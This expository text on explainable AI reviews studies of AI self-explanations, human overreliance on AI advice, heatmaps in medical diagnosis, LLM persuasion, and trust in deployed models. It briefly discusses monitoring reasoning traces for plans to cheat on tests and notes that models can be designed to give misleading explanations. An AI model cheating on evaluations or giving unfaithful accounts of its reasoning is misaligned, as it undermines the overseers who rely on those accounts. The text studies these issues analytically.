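Readers can also treat a self-explanation as an argument and check it on its merits, in which case its faithfulness doesn't matter. Anthropic's documentation shows Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 in three lines: 1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21. Anyone can verify from these that the answer is 21, however the model arrived at it. A recommendation is harder to check this way, because every fact in an argument for one advisor can be true while the argument omits the factor that decided the model's choice.

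Self-explanations are riskiest when used as a record of what the model did. A lender that must tell an applicant which principles it actually applied can't rely on a justification the model wrote afterwards. The model's raw reasoning trace is a better source. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, and suggests that it may contain enough information for monitoring even if it is incomplete. A trace that contains a plan to cheat on a test is a strong reason to investigate, but a trace without one is much weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat. For actions outside the conversation, such as editing a file or querying a database, investigators can check the software's logs, which don't depend on the model's account.

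## Helping people decide when to follow an AI's advice

Suppose the lender's model predicts whether each applicant will repay, and a loan officer decides whether to follow the prediction or overrule it. An explanation is useful to the officer if it helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. An accurate description of how the model works doesn't necessarily do this.

### Two kinds of mistake

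An officer can follow wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance, or reject right advice, which they call underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two mistakes. Suppose the officer judges 100 past applications, and the AI's advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
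|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 68 + 4 = 72 |

The explanation makes the officer agree with the AI much more often, but accuracy stays the same because the officer gains eight correct decisions and loses eight others. Accuracy can even rise while the officer gets worse at catching the AI's mistakes. If the officer followed 95% of all advice, right or wrong, 77 decisions would be correct, but the officer would catch only one of the AI's 20 mistakes.

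Some experiments ask people for a decision both before and after they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measurements, describes two ratios that use both decisions:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

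Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 1 for someone who relies on the AI perfectly, but an explanation can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was 0.3–32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone. Relative self-reliance was 1.0–24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These intervals are too wide to show how large the effects are, but people who saw examples were apparently more willing to follow both correct and incorrect advice.

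*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance on AI by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI predicts repayment for both, and only one borrower repays. Judged by outcomes, an officer who follows the AI both times relies on it appropriately once and overrelies once, although nothing distinguished the two applications. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would alone.

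Good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. In one example, an AI identifies images correctly 10% of the time, and its explanations let people see exactly when it is right. With the AI's advice, Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both use the advice almost perfectly, so a study also has to report how accurate the final decisions are. The usual goal is complementary performance, in which a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone.

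### The average effect of an explanation

Haag's 2026 meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people classified cases, and the outcome was the share they got right. Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' scores vary.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
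| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 moves an average participant to the 70th percentile of the comparison group, while an effect of 0.09 moves them only to the 54th. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. The AI was often better at the task than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI help 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%.

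Even the effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as having a high risk. The problems included poor descriptions of how researchers assigned people to groups and the removal of participants after assignment. The average effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 (not statistically significant) in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

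An average near zero could still come from large effects in opposite directions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found an average of 0.07 across a much smaller set of studies, and estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Haag's larger collection looks more uniform. When he removed five unusual results, the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15% and the average barely changed, so a small effect seems typical, with a few exceptions.

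In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were not significant. This is evidence against one type being best for everyone who receives advice, but matching the explanation to the task could still help. If attributions had an effect of 0.3 on one task and −0.1 on another, and counterfactuals had the opposite pattern, both types would average 0.1, even though choosing the right one for each task would matter a great deal. Few of the studies were designed to detect such a pattern. The meta-analysis also leaves out recourse and debugging, where people need a different kind of answer.

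### Following right advice and catching wrong advice

Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations affect the two kinds of mistake differently. Bansal's team measured this with 1,626 people. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that participants could not do well just by following its advice. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who received advice also saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as words LIME had highlighted in a review or a short argument an expert had written for a logic question.

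On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people with advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing just the advice and confidence.

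Explaining the AI's recommended answer helped people on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

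The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations, but they still had to work out the right answer when they doubted the advice, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, found a similar imbalance. Adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but people became no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

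Medical experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to assess patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw a model's predictions.

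| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. This was a clear clue that the model was using the wrong evidence, but the heatmaps restored only 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost by seeing biased advice. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no advice.

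Heatmaps also added little when the advice was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

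### Persuasion by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect people who can't easily solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

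The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. The main measure was

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
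|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Compared with that group, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so the traces seem to have given them some useful information. The criticism fits one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

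People given both sides did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, the rate for wrong answers fell only from 54.2% to 46.9%, and with 25 people per group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The approach deserves a larger trial, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces. Yet another model had written those arguments after seeing the answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

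### Explanations that make checking cheap

The clearest success comes from a task where people can check an explanation by looking at it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

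The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, where it also improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of checking the AI's answer with the effort of solving the maze. The route saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but following a highlighted route through it is quick.

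Further experiments varied the effort and the reward:

- When the explanation was a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", overreliance was no lower than with the bare recommendation. The list described the same route as the line, but checking it took much more work.
- When the line turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody followed wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version.
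- When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people overrelied less.

Overreliance therefore depends partly on how much effort people choose to put into checking the AI's advice, and a designer can reduce it by making checks easier or mistakes more consequential. But the mazes were an unusually favourable case, since every wrong recommendation came with a visible error. A feature attribution for a wrong prediction rarely contains such a clear sign of the mistake.

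### The verification condition

Fok and Weld propose that, in general, an explanation helps people make decisions to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Explanations can do this for mazes because a route is hard to find but easy to check. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the model, since people are using it to check the answer.

Two explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let someone check the AI's answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles the question. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't settle whether a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. This could be one reason Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation.

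Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Results with complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people also achieved complementary performance with only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

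This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and the distinction isn't always obvious. For example, they classified written arguments for logic questions differently from written support for trivia answers. They also count a trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, although Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had listed it among studies without complementary performance.

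Other experiments test this condition more fairly. It correctly predicts that heatmaps would do little for Jabbour's clinicians. A highlighted bone shows that the AI had a bad reason for diagnosing pneumonia, but the patient may have pneumonia anyway, so the clinician has to start the diagnosis over. The condition also fits the two 2024 experiments in which heatmaps helped factory inspectors and radiologists, who could check the marked spot for a defect or a lesion.

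Whether people can verify an AI's advice also depends on what they know. A physicist could check the derivations in Palod and colleagues' experiment line by line, but the researchers chose participants who probably couldn't. If explanations help only when they let people verify the advice, step-by-step reasoning should help experts more.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested step-by-step reasoning with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. Compared with radiologists who had no AI advice, those who received a plain diagnosis from GPT-4 were 5.0 percentage points more accurate, those who received a ranked list of five diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, and those who received its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate.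 Only the last difference was statistically significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with the reasoning than with the plain diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4's reasoning may have helped radiologists recognise right diagnoses, but there is little sign that it helped them catch wrong ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, as the condition would predict. But when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit, although the results across all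 the cases still favoured it after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness.

With the ranked list, radiologists followed 80.0% of such errors. The list offered alternatives but didn't give readers a way to decide between them.

Explanations that don't let people check the AI's answer rarely help them catch mistakes, but experts may not check the answer even when an explanation makes it possible. The maze results suggest that whether people check depends mainly on how much effort it takes, though nobody has yet shown this effect as clearly in a professional task.

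### Predictions that nobody can check

The loan officer has a harder problem than the radiologists, because she can't verify from an application that the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld note that many real decisions depend partly on chance or on facts that neither the person nor the AI can see. For example, one borrower may repay while another with the same income, debt and job has bad luck and defaults.

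An explanation can still help the officer check the facts behind a prediction, such as a recorded debt. If the figure is wrong, the officer should correct it and run the model again, because the error may not have affected the prediction. For example, a lower debt alone would not change the result for the refused applicant.

Another option is to make people think harder about the advice, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance. The measures also made people follow correct advice less often, and people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

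To judge the prediction itself, the officer has to rely on how well the model has done in similar cases. Fok and Weld compare this to how an experienced photographer normally leaves the camera's exposure on automatic but overrides it in snow. An officer might learn from repayment records that the model predicts well for salaried applicants but badly for the self-employed, and give its advice less weight when a self-employed person applies.

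## Whether explanations justify trust in a deployed system

A hospital that buys a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays has to decide whether to use it on future patients. Its radiologists can check individual answers, but the hospital needs grounds for expecting the network to keep working. Explanations often serve as those grounds. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that people often argue that a system is trustworthy because it is explainable. They reject this inference and add that using a tool can be justified without explaining it.

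### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The word "trust" can refer to several different things:

- Felt trust is a person's belief that a system will do its job, together with a willingness to accept the risk that it won't.
- Reliance is acting on the system's output. A radiologist may rely on a network she distrusts because the hospital's rules require it.
- Trustworthiness is the system's ability to do the job.
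- Justified trust is reliance on a system for which the person has good evidence that the system will do the job.

Trust in a deployed system has to concern a specific job, which Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a contract in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a network's contract might be to detect at least 90% of pneumonia cases among adults X-rayed at a particular hospital. A network that fulfils this contract may still fail with children or at another hospital.

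Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers can measure people's trust, make the system worse and measure again. If radiologists trust a network just as much after it starts missing twice as many cases, their trust came from something else, such as a polished interface. Trust in an excellent system can also be unwarranted, although it does no harm while the system stays excellent. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses these definitions, with the caveat that they simplify how people trust machines.

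Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its results. A doctor may earn a patient's trust by citing respected studies or through a long record of correct diagnoses. A record supports trust in an AI system only if the tested cases resemble future ones, conditions don't change much, and the measure of success matches what the system is trusted to do. Explanations are supposed to support trust by showing that the system reasons well.

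### Predicting when a model will fail

If a network is right about 90% of adults and 10% of children, and a hospital sees equal numbers of both, the network's overall accuracy is 50%. A doctor who knows how its accuracy differs by age can still use it safely for adults. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

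Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, base a measure of justified trust on this ability:

justified positive trust = right outputs the person expects to be right / all right outputs

justified negative trust = wrong outputs the person expects to be wrong / all wrong outputs

Someone who expects every output to be right scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

In their experiment, participants studied 25 pictures with an image classifier's outputs, and most groups also saw explanations. They then had to predict how the network would classify eight new pictures, without seeing outputs or explanations. The researchers' own method, CX-ToM, identifies concepts that would change the classification if added or removed. For example, adding wool to a goat and removing its beard and horns would change the network's classification to "sheep". The method also chooses which contrast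 to show by estimating what the person already understands. The table gives the combined justified-trust score for some of the groups.

| Explanation | Non-experts | People with computer-vision experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| SHAP | 40.9% | Not tested |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| CX-ToM | 72.1% | 74.5% |

This is good evidence that some explanations help people anticipate a model's outputs, but weaker evidence about trust in a deployed system. Each group had only 12 non-experts or five experts, and the researchers removed poor concepts and explanations by hand. The combined score also doesn't show whether people foresaw the network's failures, which matters most in a hospital. Jacovi and colleagues regard the ability to predict outputs as a sign that trust has achieved its purpose, not a measure of trust itself.

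### The argument from explanations to trust

The argument that an explanation justifies trust needs four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The person can understand it and judge whether the reasons are good.
3. The reasons seen in the examined cases will also govern future cases.
4. Those reasons make the outputs reliable.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, is only 66% sure of all four.

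**Faithfulness.** Suppose the network's output is pneumonia and a heatmap highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung. The hospital may be wrong to infer that the patch produced the answer. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture for which the heatmap explaining "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one explaining "transverse flute". Developers who show only the heatmap for the correct label can therefore create confidence in a model that is always wrong. Lenders and vendors can also design models to produce misleading explanations.

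People can test a specific claim about a model. Suppose an explanation attributes a diagnosis to a cloudy patch on an X-ray. If covering the patch removes the diagnosis and covering an equally large area elsewhere doesn't, the claim that the output depended on the patch is well supported for that X-ray. A hospital can therefore sometimes establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, but much of the evidence comes from the test rather than the explanation.

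A radiologist may understand which area a heatmap highlights and still be unable to judge the network's reasons. Afroogh and colleagues describe a doctor deciding whether to biopsy a lesion on a mammogram. A good heatmap highlights the lesion, which the doctor has already found, but gives no information about whether it is dangerous.

People may not scrutinize written reasoning, even though it gives them more to evaluate. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust in a model was most strongly associated with whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning contained an error. Those who noticed the error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as participants did when the reasoning was sound. These associations don't prove that agreement made people careless, but they show that people can trust a model despite a faulty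 explanation.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the difficulty depends on the data. A clinician can often judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, whereas a single pixel has no meaning of its own. They also point out that researchers widely misuse p-values, and that the remedy is training rather than giving up significance tests. This is a fair defence of explanations for trained users with meaningful features, but it doesn't help a patient, or a radiologist who has only a heatmap.

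Explanations of past cases may not show how a model will handle new kinds of cases. Rudin describes a network that had picked up on the word "portable" on X-rays, which referred to the type of machine and not to the patient's condition. Suppose a hospital examines this network's explanations for 300 X-rays from fixed machines, and all of them point to the lungs. The hospital then begins to use portable machines. The earlier explanations could not have shown that the network relies on the word "portable", because none of those X-rays contained it.

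One reply is that testing has the same limit and still provides useful evidence. If the label influenced the network in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such case with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Finding none would therefore be evidence that the label will rarely influence the network for future patients, if they come from the same population and the explanations would reveal the influence. The new machines violate the first condition.

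Knowing how a model works can justify trust in conditions its test statistics don't cover. For example, an engineer who knows that a network uses only the lungs in a chest scan has grounds to expect it to work on scans from a new machine that prints a new label in the corner, even without test results for that machine. But this requires knowledge of the whole model, which a collection of explanations for single cases rarely provides.

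An explanation can be faithful and clear even when the model's predictions are unsafe to act on. In a well-known case, a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A faithful explanation would include asthma as a reason for the prediction, and the model would keep treating asthma as a sign of lower risk in future patients. Using those predictions to decide who could go home would endanger the patients who most needed care.

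Sensible reasons don't guarantee accuracy. A network can base every answer on the correct part of the lung and still misread a third of the X-rays. An explanation can support trust by connecting a model to independent evidence. If it shows that the model calculates an established risk score, past trials of that score are evidence for the model. But the evidence of reliability comes from the trials, so the explanation can't replace evidence about outcomes.

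### One bad explanation and many clean ones

Explanations may be better at justifying distrust than trust. A single explanation showing that a network relied on a hospital's tag might be enough to withdraw trust, because it refutes the claim that the network never does so. Favourable explanations, however many, can't prove that claim, so they might not be enough to grant trust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) argues that designers should encourage distrust of wrong predictions instead of treating all distrust as a problem.

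False alarms complicate this, because heatmaps of normal networks can highlight a tag too. Suppose 10% of networks like this one rely on the tag. For an X-ray that contains the tag, suppose the heatmap highlights it for 90% of the networks that rely on it and 60% of those that don't. After the hospital sees a highlighted tag, the probability that its network relies on the tag is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

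The alarming heatmap raised the probability only from 10% to 14%. A clean heatmap of the same X-ray would have lowered it to 3%, so here the clean result is more informative.

The opposite holds for X-rays without the tag. If even a network that relies on the tag gives clean heatmaps when the tag is absent, a thousand clean heatmaps leave the probability at 10%. How much a result should change the probability depends on how differently the two kinds of network behave in the test, not on whether the result is favorable.

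The asymmetry returns once the hospital confirms its suspicion by pasting the tag into X-rays of healthy patients. Suppose this changes most answers for 95% of the networks that rely on the tag and 2% of the others, and that the test errs independently of the heatmap. A positive result then raises the probability that the network relies on the tag from 14% to 89%. That is good reason to stop using the network, at least on X-rays with tags. The heatmap alone justifies a test, and perhaps a short suspension if mistakes would be serious, but permanently withdrawing the network on that evidence would often deprive patients of a good one.

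Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. Distrust involves a belief that the system may fail the person, and the pasted tags support that belief. A hospital that has only clean heatmaps has no such belief, but it doesn't yet have grounds for trust either.

### Interpretable models as the alternative

Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using a model that people can follow. The model's own rules are the explanation, so the explanation is faithful and applies to future cases as well as past ones. People can also combine such a model with information it lacks. Rudin suspects that many judges who use the COMPAS score don't know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, an omission that would be obvious in a short model.

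Complicated models also create more opportunities for mistakes. If people have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 COMPAS factors wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

Rudin argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. She calls the opposite view, which many developers hold, a myth. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

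Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time, that companies may earn less from them, and that a rule applied too broadly could discourage useful work by industry.

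There are three main replies:

- An equally accurate interpretable model may not exist. Rudin says she has not met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she also accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli would instead let a Bayesian network, an explicit map of probabilities and dependencies, do the reasoning, while a language model turns text into its inputs. This leaves an opaque step, and Leonelli calls the translation between the two models unsolved.
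- Approximate explanations may be good enough for some purposes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can improve people's practical understanding of a black box, make doctors working with AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions.
- Following a model's rules doesn't show that its answers are right. The reader knows every rule of the loan model from the start of this text, but nothing in those rules reveals whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans.

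Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes is strong where a simple model performs as well. Her weaker rule, which would require organizations that deploy a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, would at least show where that is true. A simple model removes the doubt about whether an explanation matches what the model does, and much of the doubt about how it will handle future cases, but the lender or hospital still has to measure results.

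### Reliability without explanation

According to what *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the "Validation View", the more accurate and reliable a diagnostic model is, the less it needs an explanation. On this view, the model is like aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* adds that hospitals rarely demand such explanations from people. For example, a doctor's decision to admit someone to intensive care may rest partly on intuition.

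The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people should trust the results of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow the calculation: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes how later work extends the theory to neural networks.

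The comparison with medicines has weaknesses. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that a drug's measured effects are supposed to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Cinà and colleagues instead compare AI to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator must control their known failure modes. They also question the idealised picture of clinical trials, which are slow, expensive, and often include unrepresentative patients.

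*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves that a reliable model and a compromised one can have identical accuracy, calibration and confidence, yet behave differently when conditions change. For example, a network that relies on a tag in chest images can perform as well as one that relies on the lungs, until the tag disappears. The paper concludes that detecting this kind of failure requires examining the model's structure.

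The proof is a good reason not to certify a network from its test scores alone, but it doesn't justify relying on ordinary post-hoc explanations, which may miss the tag too. The hospital can also remove the tag and test both networks again, since that change makes them behave differently. Thinking of the right change is hard, but an explanation may suggest it.

*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that allocating medical resources fairly requires explainability as well as accuracy. A patient who doesn't get an intensive-care bed has a claim to know why, even if the model is usually right. This is a serious objection to judging a model by accuracy alone, but it concerns what the hospital owes the patient, not whether the model's predictions are reliable.

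### The call to abandon post-hoc explanation

Afroogh and colleagues go further than the defenders of testing. They want researchers to abandon post-hoc explanation as a basis for users' trust in complex models, and experts in the relevant field to verify and certify performance instead. Patients already take acetaminophen (paracetamol) because clinical tests support it and they trust their doctors, even though scientists don't fully understand how it works. Users could likewise rely on AI outputs that experts have verified. Developers would keep the explanation tools for debugging, but call them "model-centered interpretability" so that nobody mistakes their results for explanations of the world.

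The argument includes a dilemma about the simplified second model that many methods use. If it matches the original completely, one of the two is redundant, as Rudin also argues. If it doesn't, somebody has to explain how the two differ, which requires a third model, then a fourth, and so on. But a partial match doesn't require this endless series, because a person can use an imperfect model after learning how large its errors are. The dilemma also doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, which need no second model.

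Their experimental evidence is stronger, though they overstate some of it. They warn that explanations can do harm, and cite Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians who received biased advice. But those clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without them, so the study shows that heatmaps failed to protect them from the biased advice, but not that heatmaps reduced their accuracy.

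Afroogh and colleagues argue that expert approval can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful, and would produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is right if the experts judge only whether an explanation sounds sensible. But experts who alter the input to test an explanation's claims are doing the verification that Afroogh and colleagues recommend. Their proposal is most convincing as a rule that vendors can't use explanations as evidence of reliability. If it banned showing explanations to users, it would also exclude the marked lesions and defects that have helped radiologists and factory inspectors.

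### Different explanations for different ends

Yao rejects the assumption that there is one thing called an explanation, which either works or doesn't. He distinguishes four types by what people want to change or achieve:

- a diagnostic explanation exposes a model's mechanism, so that a developer can repair it;
- an explication makes an output understandable to a person;
- an expectation explanation identifies stable patterns in the model's behaviour;
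- a role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting.

On this view, a heatmap succeeds if it helps an engineer find a tag, even if it gives a patient no reason to trust the network. Trust in a deployed system depends mostly on the last two types. The hospital needs to know how the network behaves across its patients, and also who acts on the output, who can overrule it and what happens after a mistake.

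Cinà and colleagues take a similar position on medical AI. They treat thorough evaluation as the default and decide separately for each tool whether it needs explanations. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need them, while a tool that predicts complications may need them if doctors have to assess the reasons for the risk. Explanations can also help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial.

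Because explanations can serve different purposes, a vendor whose explanation fails at one task can excuse the failure by claiming that it was meant for another. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the vendor to state the explanation's purpose in advance and provide results for that purpose.

### What a hospital would have to do

The table applies the four positions to the pneumonia network.

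| Position | Test results | Monitoring after deployment | Outside audit | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use interpretable models | Compare the network with the best interpretable model | Check that the rules still predict well | Let auditors read the model | The model's own rules |
| Rely on tested performance | Test at this hospital, on each type of X-ray machine | Compare outputs with confirmed diagnoses | Have outsiders repeat the tests | Optional |
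| Abandon post-hoc explanation for users | Have medical experts design the tests and certify the results | Keep audit trails and let experts challenge outputs | Have a panel of independent experts verify performance | For developers only |
| Match explanations to their ends | Require them whatever the explanations show | Include clinicians' reports of strange reasons | Test each explanation for its stated purpose | Different ones for engineers, doctors and patients |

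All four positions require evidence about results, so the hospital can start by gathering it without settling the philosophical dispute. It could test the network on recent X-rays from both fixed and portable machines, then run it alongside the radiologists for several months without showing them its answers. An auditor could repeat the tests with tags removed and report the results separately for different groups of patients.

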